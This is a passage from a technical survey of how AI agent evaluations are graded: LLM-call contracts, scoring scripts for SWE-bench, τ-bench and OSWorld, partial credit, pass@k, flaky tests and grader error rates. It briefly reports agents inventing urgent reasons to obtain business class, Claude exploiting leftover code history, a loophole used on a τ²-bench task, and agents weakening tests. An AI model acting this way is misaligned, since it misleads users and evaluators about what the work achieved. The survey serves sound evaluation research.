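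The studies above add contracts to agents from outside. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined the contracts that developers already write. They studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a model and acts on its reply. They distinguish three levels of protection, which the refund amount can illustrate:

- **Stated in the prompt.** The instructions tell the model to refund only the price of the returned item, and no code checks that it does.
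- **Checked by code.** The program compares the amount with the price and rejects a mismatch.
- **Impossible to violate.** The refund tool has no field for the amount. The agent names the returned item, and the tool looks up the price, so the agent has no way to request $80 for a $30 item.

Code checked 70.5% of the 5,017 constraints that Weng and colleagues found, and the system's design made another 7.6% impossible to violate. The rest existed only in prompts, including 268 that code could easily have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list.

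To find out what was missing, Weng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write an expected contract for each call from a description of its purpose, without access to the code. They then compared each contract with the program's checks. Human reviewers checked the expected contracts and the comparisons. Code checks came both before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of calls met every condition of their expected contract.

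Many checks test the form of a reply but not its meaning. Others wrongly allow an action when the check itself fails. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the call.

The 5.3% figure makes the systems look worse than they probably are, because a call fails if even one condition is unmet, and other analysts might require less of the same code. Weng and colleagues judged that only 17% of the 1,697 gaps could be exploited. They traced the most relevant of these to 60 distinct weaknesses and triggered 38. Enforcing the missing condition in code stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases.

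### Turning policy into predicates

All these formulas depend on basic conditions, or predicates, such as `verified` and `confirmed`. A person or a model has to define these predicates, and an error in a definition affects every verdict that relies on it.

Two of Kamath and colleagues' formulas do not match the τ-bench policy. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and zip code, but the printed formula accepts only the email lookup. It would block an agent that had correctly identified a customer by name and zip code. The refund formula is too permissive because it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains `gift_card`, although the policy requires an existing card. Unless the refund tool checks further, the money could go to a card that does not exist or belongs to someone else.

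These may be simplifications for the sake of the example, but they limit what the main result can mean. Enforcement raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100% and GPT-5's from 83.7% to 100%. The system guarantees that the agent obeys the formulas, which protects the shop only as far as the formulas match the policy.

Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. One keyword for approvals was `ack`, which also matched unrelated Slack tools. After they fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

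Language models can draft the formulas, and Xiao and colleagues had people review the drafts before use. MENTOR automates more of the work by having one model translate a written manual into formulas while another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas' results with the labels, and the models revise whatever disagrees. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the formulas capture every requirement. The comparison will miss an error if both models misread the manual in the same way.

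Free text causes the same difficulty during a run. If `confirmed` holds whenever the agent sends a message containing the word "refund", then "We cannot refund you" counts as a confirmation. MENTOR uses a language model to interpret such text, which brings back the unpredictability that the formulas were supposed to remove. Even a correct reading may not be enough, because the text itself may be false. In Anand and colleagues' travel tests, business class required an urgent reason, and agents often invented one.

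## Scoring scripts that grade the finished task

The refund contract accepted an $80 refund on order A17 because checking for the right amount would have required repeating the shop's whole refund calculation. A scoring script avoids this by grading one known task, so its author can work out in advance that the shop owes $30 and write that number into the script. The script works only for that order, so developers run scoring scripts on test tasks, not live customers.

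### A script for the refund task

The script receives the shop's database as it was before the run and as the agent left it:

```
function score(start, final):
    if start or final did not load:
        return "could not be determined"

    expected = copy of start
    add to expected.refunds: order "A17", amount 30.00

    ignored = {refunds.id, refunds.created_at, customers.last_seen}

    for each table T in expected or final:
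        want = sorted rows of expected.T, without ignored fields
        have = sorted rows of final.T, without ignored fields
        if want and have differ:
            report the missing rows and the extra rows
            return "fail"

    return "pass"
```

The payment system gives each refund a new number and time, so these fields never match and the script has to skip them. Sorting removes differences in row order but keeps duplicates, so two refunds of $30 do not match one. The loop covers every table, so the script can detect unwanted changes in tables unrelated to the refund. This applies the frame condition from the previous section once, at the end of the run.

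| What the agent did | Verdict | Difference from the expected database |
|---|---|---|
| Refunded $30 | Pass | None |
| Refunded $80 | Fail | $30 refund missing, $80 refund extra |
| Refunded $30 twice | Fail | One refund extra |
| Refunded $30 and changed the delivery address | Fail | Customer's row differs |
| Reported a $30 refund but paid nothing | Fail | $30 refund missing |
| Refunded $30 without checking the customer's identity | Pass | None |

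The last verdict is wrong because the script does not read the trace.

The list of ignored fields also needs care. If it omits `last_seen`, which changes whenever a customer logs in, the script could mark correct runs as failures. But if shop policy sets a deadline for refunds and the list includes `created_at`, the script will miss late refunds.

### SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to get expected results without writing them by hand. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an accepted code change that resolved a reported issue and edited the project's tests. Jimenez and colleagues ran these tests once without the developer's solution and once with it. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, and one that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test. Tests that failed with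 the developer's solution do not count.

To grade an agent, the script does the following:

1. It restores the project to its state before the developer's change and installs it.
2. It adds the developer's tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. If this fails, it tries to repair the patch's formatting, and if the repaired patch fails too, the score is 0.
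4. It runs the tests and extracts each test's result from the log.
5. It counts the task as resolved if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test appears in the log as passed. A missing test counts as a fail.

Suppose the shop's refund function contains the `Math.max` mistake, and a customer complains of being refunded for a whole order. A test that `refundDue(80, 30, 0)` returns 30 would be fail-to-pass. A test that `refundDue(80, 80, 0)` returns 80 would be pass-to-pass, because the maximum and minimum of two equal numbers are the same. A patch that always returns 30 passes the first test and fails the second. A patch that returns `price` and ignores earlier refunds would pay $30 to a customer with only $20 left to refund, but it passes both tests because neither covers that case.

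Jimenez and colleagues name six possible outcomes for a patch that applies successfully:

| Fail-to-pass tests | All pass-to-pass tests pass | Some pass-to-pass tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Resolved | Breaking Resolved |
| Some pass | Partially Resolved | Work in Progress |
| None pass | No-Op | Regression |

Only tasks marked "Resolved" count towards the score. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so most tests check that the agent hasn't broken existing behavior, and often only one checks whether it fixed the problem. Jimenez and colleagues excluded tasks whose tests call a function introduced by the developer's solution, because an agent could not guess the function's name.

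*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) has the agent write the tests for new behaviour. In each of its 199 tasks, the agent adds to or restructures a numerical computing library, and a run passes if every test in the project passes afterwards, including the agent's own. Tasks are easier to produce this way because nobody has to write tests for each one. But an agent that misunderstands the request may build the same misunderstanding into its code and its tests. Yan and Kjolstad audited the runs for empty tests and weakened old ones, and they caution that a pass does not show that the new feature is complete. The strongest agent passed 64.8% of the tasks.

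### τ-bench

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, uses a reference solution to produce the expected database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the score as a product, *r* = *r*_action × *r*_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. Chen describes how the code obtains the first factor by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the contents of a database. In practice, two databases have the same hash only if their contents are identical. The script works in these steps:

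1. It computes the hash of the database that the agent left.
2. It resets the database and replays the reference actions that write to it.
3. It computes the hash of the result. If the two hashes match, *r*_action is 1.
4. It searches the agent's messages for required pieces of text. If all of them occur, *r*_output is 1.
5. It multiplies the two factors.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. Shop policy allows either a return or an exchange on the same order, but not both. The customer wants whichever saves more money and asks how much each would save. The reference solution is a single call that returns the bottle, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

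The agent can look up any number of records and word its messages freely. But the text search is crude. It passes a message that attaches each amount to the wrong option and fails one that rounds $54.04 to $54.

Comparing hashes is fair only if a task has exactly one correct final database. Yao and colleagues therefore specify the simulated customer's preferences closely, because a customer who picked a different payment method in each run would produce a different database each time. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. They also acknowledge that an agent may pass without doing the task correctly. An agent violates the policy if it makes the return without asking the customer to confirm, but it still leaves the right database.

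### OSWorld

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. Its results can be a spreadsheet, a browser setting or an open window, so no single comparison fits all 369 tasks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, give each task its own configuration file, which determines how the task begins and how the script grades it:

1. Before the run, the software restores a saved virtual machine and opens the task's files and programs.
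2. After the run, it prepares the evidence, for example by saving a file or reopening an application.
3. Getter functions fetch what the task needs, such as the finished spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or a description of the elements on screen.
4. An evaluator function examines this material and returns a number from 0 to 1.

For a task to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks whether any from Amazon remain. If the right answer changes over time, as a research paper's citation count does, a getter looks up the current value during grading.

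Step 2 can affect what the score means. If the script saves an open document before reading it, the score can't show whether the agent saved it.

The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions, and writing and examining the evaluation for one task took about two hours on average. Some applications do not expose their data in a readable form, so Xie and colleagues sometimes had to work out how a program stores it, as with encrypted account information in the email program Thunderbird. Unlike a hash of a whole database, an evaluator covers only the data its author chose to fetch. The cookie check would pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, unless the check also tested that the cookies that should have been kept were still there.

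### What the agent says and what changed

An agent can claim to have issued a refund that the payment system rejected. The claim is weak evidence because it comes from the model being evaluated. It is less reliable than the database record, which the payment system writes when it executes the refund.

Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, which checks that an order exists in the site's stored data and not only that a confirmation page appeared. Even a refund that the shop's database lists as processed could fail at the customer's bank.

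Some tasks require the agent to give the user information, as when a customer in τ-bench asks how much each option would save. A script then has to check the reply as well as the database. τ-bench multiplies the two results, so a correct reply scores zero if the database check fails.

OSWorld also includes 30 impossible tasks, such as ones involving a feature that no longer exists, where the agent gets full credit for declaring the task infeasible. An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would score 8.1%, higher than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024. That score would be low today. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the benchmark's successor, cites a score of 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the original.

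### Grading the route

SWE-bench, τ-bench and OSWorld mostly grade the final state rather than the steps the agent took to reach it. Anthropic recommends this as a default because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not expect, and a script that requires a fixed sequence of tool calls would reject those approaches. However, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* warns that a script that checks only the outcome can reward an invalid shortcut.

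A developer can decide for each requirement whether to check the final state or the sequence of steps. In the refund task, the agent can look up the order before or after the return, but it must verify the customer before paying. The script can combine the database comparison with the temporal rule on identity checks and leave the other steps unrestricted. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for desktop agents, takes a similar approach by placing checkpoints at key points of the process and allowing alternative paths between them.

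A script can also go wrong by checking too little of the final state. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the places the route passes through, so an agent could get credit for a driving route. The travel mode is part of the final state, so the script's author can fix this by checking the mode too, without examining the agent's steps.

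### One expected state or several

The refund script compares the database with one expected state. If the shop lets the customer choose between a card refund and store credit, two final states are correct. The script can list both and accept a match with either. With more choices, the list soon becomes too long, and it is easier to state conditions that every correct result must meet, such as a single $30 refund by any method the policy allows.

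SWE-bench grades by checking conditions, since its tests accept any code that behaves as required. This method is more likely than an exact comparison to accept wrong results, because anything the conditions don't cover can be wrong, as in the cookie example. An exact comparison is more likely to reject correct results.

Another option is to change the task until it has only one correct result, as Yao and colleagues did. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the developers accept variations in format when the range of valid results is limited. Otherwise they tighten the instructions or remove the task. This makes grading more reliable but shifts the benchmark towards work with predictable answers, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well an agent handles vague customer requests.

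### Partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring works well for short tasks, but the median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Under it, an agent that missed one late step would score the same as one that never started. The benchmark therefore scores each task on an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The script tests all of them on the final state, so agents can meet them in any order. Programs award most of the credit, and LLM judges account for 11.5% of the total score.

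Let *s*ᵢ be the score on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and *N* the number of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that uses part of this benchmark, defines the two overall scores as percentages:

- **Partial** = 100 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*N*, with *n* = *N*
- **Binary** = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1)/*N*

The best agent in OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Such a gap is expected when tasks have many checkpoints. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only 25% of the tasks. Real checkpoints depend on each other, so this is only a rough guide.

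The two scores can also rank agents differently. Suppose two agents each handle ten refund tasks with four equally weighted checkpoints: the amount is right, the money goes to the original card, the customer receives a confirmation, and nothing else changes. Agent A completes five tasks and does nothing on the other five, which still passes the last checkpoint. Agent B completes two tasks and omits only the confirmation in the other eight.

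| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with 4 of 4 checkpoints | 5 | 2 |
| Tasks with 3 of 4 checkpoints | 0 | 8 |
| Tasks with 1 of 4 checkpoints | 5 | 0 |
| Binary score | 50% | 20% |
| Partial score | (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25)/10 = 62.5% | (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.75)/10 = 80% |

A shop would probably prefer agent B, since every customer got the right refund. But if B had sent every confirmation and paid the wrong amount in those eight tasks, both its scores would be unchanged, and the shop would surely prefer A.

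Such a reversal occurred in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 82 engineering assignments, each with an ordered list of criteria. GLM-5.1 completed more assignments than Qwen3.5-27B (59.8% against 56.1%), but Qwen3.5-27B made more progress on average (79.1% against 75.1%). The models' totals differ by only about three assignments, which is weak evidence that either model is better.

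Their progress measure is also stricter than a share of checkpoints. It is ℓ/*n*, where *n* is the number of criteria and ℓ is the number met before the first failure in the list. An agent that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90% if it misses the last one and 0% if it misses the first. This makes sense if later criteria build on earlier ones, but otherwise the score depends on the arbitrary order of the list.

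### Weights and required conditions

In SWE-bench and τ-bench, a run passes only if it meets every condition. Anthropic also describes weighted scoring, where a run passes if its combined score reaches a threshold, and hybrids of the two methods. It argues for partial credit with an example: a refund agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

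A weighted score can let minor successes compensate for a serious error. With the four equal checkpoints above and a threshold of 75%, an incorrect refund of $80 on order A17 would still pass if it went to the right card, the customer received a confirmation and nothing else changed.

Weighted scores can also reward an agent for doing nothing, as they did for agent A. If SWE-bench scored patches by the share of tests passed, a patch that changes nothing would score 98% on a task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

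One remedy is to give a run no credit if it makes a serious error. Let *g* be 1 if the agent refunded no more than $30 and changed nothing else, and 0 otherwise. Let each *c*ₖ be 1 if the agent achieved a particular result, such as paying the full $30 or sending the confirmation, and 0 otherwise, with weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1. The score is then *g* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …). An agent that refunds $80 gets 0 because *g* is 0, and an agent that does nothing gets 0 because every *c*ₖ is 0. An agent that pays $30 but doesn't send the confirmation still gets credit for the refund.

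## Reproducibility of verdicts

Suppose the refund agent handles order A17 and the scoring script passes the run. A developer can try to repeat that result in three ways:

- **Same work, same machine:** run the script again on the saved database.
- **Same work, another machine:** copy the saved database to a different computer and run the script there.
- **Same agent, new attempt:** give the agent the task again and score the new run.

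If rerunning a check on the same saved database changes the verdict, the cause is the check or the software and hardware around it, because the agent's work is the same. A failure on a new attempt may instead come from the agent, which could have refunded the wrong amount this time.

When a whole run is repeated, the verdict can change because of the agent or because of the check. In the AgentRewind experiments, Zhuang and colleagues ran four strategies with two models on 82 assignments, three times each. In 490 of the 656 combinations (74.7%), the three runs either all succeeded or all failed. The scoring programs could account for at most the other 25.3%, and probably account for far less, since agreement ranged from 48.8% to 90.2% depending on the strategy and model while the scoring programs stayed the same. To measure the check alone, a developer has to save the finished work and grade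 it repeatedly.

### pass@k and pass^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k = *p*^*k*.

If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. Its pass@10 is almost 100%, and its pass^10 is 6%.

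Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time. A coding agent can write three patches and keep one that passes the tests, but a refund agent serving live customers can't discard a wrong attempt, because the money has already been paid out. In a blog post, Brooker (2026) objects that pass@k makes almost anything look good at a fairly low *k*, just as ten rolls of a six-sided die produce at least one six 84% of the time. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person waiting for the result.

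The formulas apply to a single task, so developers have to compute pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging them. If an agent always succeeds on three quarters of its tasks and always fails the rest, its average success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 75%. Applying the formulas to that average would give the wrong pass@3 and pass^3.

Errors in the check also add up over attempts. If a script randomly fails 2% of correct runs, a perfect agent has a pass^10 of 82%. If it randomly passes 2% of incorrect runs, an agent that never succeeds has a pass@10 of 18%.

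### Flaky tests

Software developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, distinguishes flakiness from variation in an agent's behaviour. Developers usually treat flakiness as a defect to remove, but they have to expect an agent's behaviour to vary and measure how much it does. The framework also uses sequential testing to reduce the number of runs.

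Flaky tests can be hard to find. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey that found 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186 in open-source Python projects. Test order accounted for 59% of these, and infrastructure problems for 28%. The survey's researchers estimated that a developer must run a passing test about 170 times to be 95% confident that it isn't flaky.

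Even after many consistent runs on a developer's computer, a test may well be flaky elsewhere. Leal and colleagues took 137 of the survey's flaky tests, none of which depended on test order, and scheduled 100 ordinary runs of each on new hardware and 100 under heavy processor and memory load. Only 62 tests (45.3%) both passed and failed, and 61 passed every time. They ran each test alone, so some may fail only when the other tests in their suite also run.

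Tests that agents write may be especially prone to flakiness. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests by agents and people in open-source projects, and finds patterns linked to unpredictable values in 5.2% of the agents' tests and 3.1% of the human ones. File access appears in 4.4% of the agents' tests and 3.5% of the human ones. A test that contains one of these patterns may still be stable.

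### Causes and remedies

Even a script that applies fixed rules can give different verdicts if it reads something that changes between gradings. The table shows how this could happen in the refund task.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The script compares the order date with today's date, so a refund within the deadline fails a month later | Store a fixed date with the task |
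| Randomness | The script inspects a random sample of orders for unwanted changes | Fix the random seed or inspect every order |
| Network | The script looks up an exchange rate online | Save the rate with the task |
| Dependency versions | A new version of the database library returns amounts as text | Fix every version and save the complete software environment |
| Processor load | The script waits five seconds for the confirmation email, which arrives after six | Reserve enough processor time and memory, and check repeatedly until a generous time limit |
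| Earlier runs | The database still contains a refund from the previous run | Restore the database and start a fresh environment for every run |

Processor load caused the clearest failures in Leal and colleagues' experiment. One test starts a timer, sleeps for one second and requires the measured time to be within 10 milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 ordinary runs and failed 6 of 100 under load. Another test makes two web requests through a program that records them, then immediately checks that both were recorded. It never failed in ordinary runs but failed 51 of 100 under load, because the check often ran before the program had recorded the second request.

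A test of a randomized search algorithm failed in 5 ordinary runs and 11 runs under load, so load made no clear difference. The algorithm starts from random points and sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution. A fixed seed would make the verdict repeatable, but the test would then cover only one set of starting points. If the algorithm is supposed to work most of the time, a better check would run it with many fixed seeds and require a minimum number of successes.

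Limits on processor time and memory can affect the agent as well as the check. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the choice of infrastructure can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, adopted that study's method for version 4.0. The benchmark's developers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not change the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, though the developers also repaired or removed some tasks.

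Leftover data can wrongly raise or lower scores. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the code history from earlier attempts. Chen's τ-bench harness had a similar fault, since it graded databases that already contained the reference solution's result.

### An audit of scoring programs

Developers can look for these causes in a check's source code before running it. Zhuang and colleagues did this for AgentRewind's 82 scoring programs, which have 379 lines on average. None draws a random number or uses the network, but two read the clock. One sets file times by a fixed offset, which cannot change the verdict. The other waits a limited time for a local service to start, so a slow machine could turn a pass into a fail.

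Zhuang and colleagues conclude that identical final states always receive identical verdicts, though they note that the program that waits for a service is a possible exception. Another could arise when a scoring program runs code that the agent wrote or repaired. In one assignment, the agent must repair a program that searches for leaked passwords, and the program's unit tests must pass. If the agent's code behaves randomly, the verdict can vary even though the scoring program uses no random numbers.

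*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to decide whether the test is flaky, because flakiness also depends on the environment. Auditing a check's code can reveal that it reads the clock or lacks a random seed, but measuring how often its verdict changes requires repeated grading.

### GameEngineBench

Verdicts can be very stable under regrading even when the software under test is unpredictable. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven combinations of model and harness on 110 programming tasks in Unreal Engine, software for building video games. The tests run the finished code in a live game session, and in 71 tasks other players' copies of the game connect to a server. The time needed to draw a frame or deliver a message varies between sessions, so no session can be repeated exactly.

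La and colleagues designed the tests to tolerate this variation. Each grading run starts in a fresh environment, and the tests use fixed positions and scripted actions where possible. To check that damage to a character reaches another player's copy, a test applies the damage and then looks for the new health value at every frame until a time limit, rather than assuming the message will arrive within a certain number of frames.

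When La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, every verdict stayed the same, although 10 of 11,307 test results changed. A submission must pass every test, so all 10 changes must have occurred in submissions that also failed another test. A score based on the share of tests passed would have changed slightly.

Four tests remain sensitive to processor load. One of them failed a reference solution twice, then passed it when La and colleagues reran the test on an idle machine. They report the results before and after these reruns, which matters because rerunning only the failures can hide a flaky test. La and colleagues also note that the agents' work is not reproducible in the same way. Each combination attempted each task once, so the study cannot show how often an agent would succeed again.

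### Rerunning an archive of evaluations

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, tested whether conclusions drawn from old verdicts hold up when the checks run again. They used the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent modifies its own code and tests the new versions on SWE-bench tasks. Each archived evaluation grades one agent version's patch for one task. They reran 1,929 of the 6,006 evaluations, three times each with four processors and three times each with a quarter of a processor, without having any agent write new code.

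The verdicts hardly varied on one machine. With four processors, only two evaluations, both of the same task, gave mixed verdicts. Those two were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed with less processor time.

Another 23 evaluations (1.19%) disagreed with the archive in all six reruns. In nine, the tests fetch a web page, but the reruns had no network access. In seven, the benchmark's maintainers had since removed a required test. The cause of the remaining seven disagreements, all on one Django task, is unknown. These evaluations passed all 42 runs on the first machine but failed all 42 when one of the researchers repeated the experiment on a second machine, with database errors like those in the archived logs. Repeated grading on only one of these machines would not have shown that the verdicts could change.

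The two machines agreed on 99.49% of all 11,574 runs. Ding and colleagues also used the second machine to compare the original container images, which are saved copies of the software environment, with newly rebuilt ones. The rebuilt images changed 16 majority verdicts (0.83%). In eight of these cases, the patch failed every run with the original image and passed every run with the rebuilt one. The two images had different versions of pytest, the program that runs the tests, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

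None of these changes affected the two conclusions that Ding and colleagues examined. The best agent version, which had solved 100 of 200 tasks, stayed ahead of the runner-up, which had solved 87. The full system also stayed ahead of two reduced variants, whose best versions had solved 23 of 59 and 14 of 60.

The margins were large, however. At least 13 verdicts would have had to change to replace the best agent, and at least 7 to change the order of the variants. There were 23 disagreements with the archive, but almost all affected versions of the full system, and they cancelled out for its best version. Closer rankings could easily change. According to the forum post *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard differ by no more than statistical noise.

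Ding and colleagues also kept the archive's history fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses verdicts to choose which versions to develop further, so if a few early verdicts had been different, the search could have produced different agents. Testing this would require rerunning the whole search.

### What 59 patches can exclude

In another experiment, Ding and colleagues examined the offline option in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. This option is a remedy for unstable networks, but some Go projects download other software during testing, so a correct patch could fail without a network. They graded patches that the benchmark had accepted, both with and without access to such downloads.

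The comparison was possible for 281 patches. For 222 of them, in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, the two setups were identical, so these patches could not reveal any harm from the offline option. The setups differed for the other 59 patches, which were for 25 Go tasks, and none of these was rejected with the offline option.

This does not show that the risk is zero. If the option rejects a share *r* of such patches, and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejection among 59 is (1 − *r*)^59:

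| True rejection rate | Chance of no rejection among 59 patches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 3% | 16.6% |
| 1% | 55.3% |

If the true rejection rate were 10%, the 59 exposed patches would almost certainly have included at least one rejection, but at a rate of 3% there would have been none about one time in six. The usual 95% upper limit is 4.95%, the rate at which the chance of seeing no rejections falls to 5%. Ding and colleagues wanted to know whether the rate reaches 3%, and they would have needed 99 exposed patches without a rejection to exclude that. Using all 281 patches would lower the limit to 1.1%, but the option could not have affected 222 of them.

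Even the 4.95% limit may be too low, because several patches solve the same task and may need the same downloads. If only the tasks are independent, the limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. The comparison also left out another 13 Go patches, some because they failed even with the downloads available. Counting all 13 as rejections would raise the limit for patches to 27.17%.

A follow-up with 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive. The reference solution for one task failed one of its three runs with the downloads available, and the researchers had decided beforehand that such a failure would invalidate the result. Two accepted patches each hit the same crash once offline, so a flaky test may have caused all three failures.

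### A cache built from the reference solution

Another way to grade without a network is to save the necessary downloads in advance. A developer can apply the reference solution, record which software versions it needs and store them in a cache. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache for 11 Go tasks, chosen because their reference solutions change the project's dependencies.

The reference solution passed with the cache on all 11 tasks, but the cache caused 6 of 15 other accepted patches to fail. In one task, patches from three models each used a library version that the reference solution did not need, so the cache did not contain it. All 6 patches passed once Ding and colleagues added the missing versions. The researchers selected tasks where this problem was likely, so 6 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often it occurs in general. Still, testing a new grading setup only on the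 reference solution can miss false rejections, which a developer can find by also grading other patches that the benchmark has already accepted.

The cache removed the network as a source of variation, and each of the 6 patches failed in all three runs. The verdicts were consistent, but the benchmark's own tests accept these patches. Similarly, a refund script that expects $80 for order A17 will reject the correct $30 refund every time, on any machine.

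## How often verdicts are wrong and how checks are tested

Repeated grading cannot reveal an error that a check makes every time. Finding such errors requires comparing the check's verdicts with a more reliable judgment of the same work. Researchers have done this for several agent benchmarks, and some of the errors they found were large enough to change which agent ranked first.

### How errors change a score

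Let *q* be an agent's true success rate, the share of its runs that are correct. Let *α* be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect runs that the check passes, and *β* the false rejection rate, the share of correct runs that it fails. The passing runs then consist of 1 − *β* of the correct runs and *α* of the incorrect ones:

observed pass rate = (1 − *β*)*q* + *α*(1 − *q*) = *α* + (1 − *α* − *β*)*q*

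With *α* = 0.20 and *β* = 0.05, an agent's expected score is 0.20 + 0.75*q*, where *q* is its true success rate. An agent that succeeds in 60% of runs scores 65%, and one that succeeds in 40% scores 50%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 15, so a developer needs more test runs to tell them apart. If *α* + *β* were 1, every agent would have the same expected score.

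The better agent still ranks first here because both agents have the same *α* and *β*. But agents make different mistakes, and a check may catch one agent's mistakes more often than another's. Suppose the script for order A17 only looks for some refund on the order:

| | Refunds $30 | Refunds $80 | Refunds nothing | *α* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0 | 60% |
| Agent B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 70% |

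Agent B is worse but scores higher, because the script accepts half of its mistakes and none of agent A's. False rejections can also reverse a ranking, for example if the script rejects "30.00" and only one agent writes amounts that way.

A developer who knows both error rates can calculate the true success rate as *q* = (*p* − *α*)/(1 − *α* − *β*), where *p* is the observed pass rate. Audits often report the share of passing work that is incorrect, *α*(1 − *q*)/*p*, rather than *α* itself. In the example with *α* = 0.20, this share is 12% for the stronger agent and 24% for the weaker one, so a share measured on one group of agents doesn't apply to another.

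Both error rates also depend on what counts as correct. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight task that Opus 4.5 failed after using a loophole. That verdict is a false rejection only if the loophole was legitimate.

### Correct patches that fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

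- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require implementation details that the task description does not mention. In one task from Pylint, a Python linter, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks like this from the original SWE-bench.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** require behaviour that the description does not ask for. In one SymPy task, the developer's change fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
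- **Other flaws (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. The total may be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks. The 59.4% is also not a value for *β*, because it counts tasks rather than patches, and a narrow test may still accept many correct patches.

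The audit also suggests that *β* differs between models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, a Django task, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. A model without this memory could write an equally good patch and still fail the tests. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

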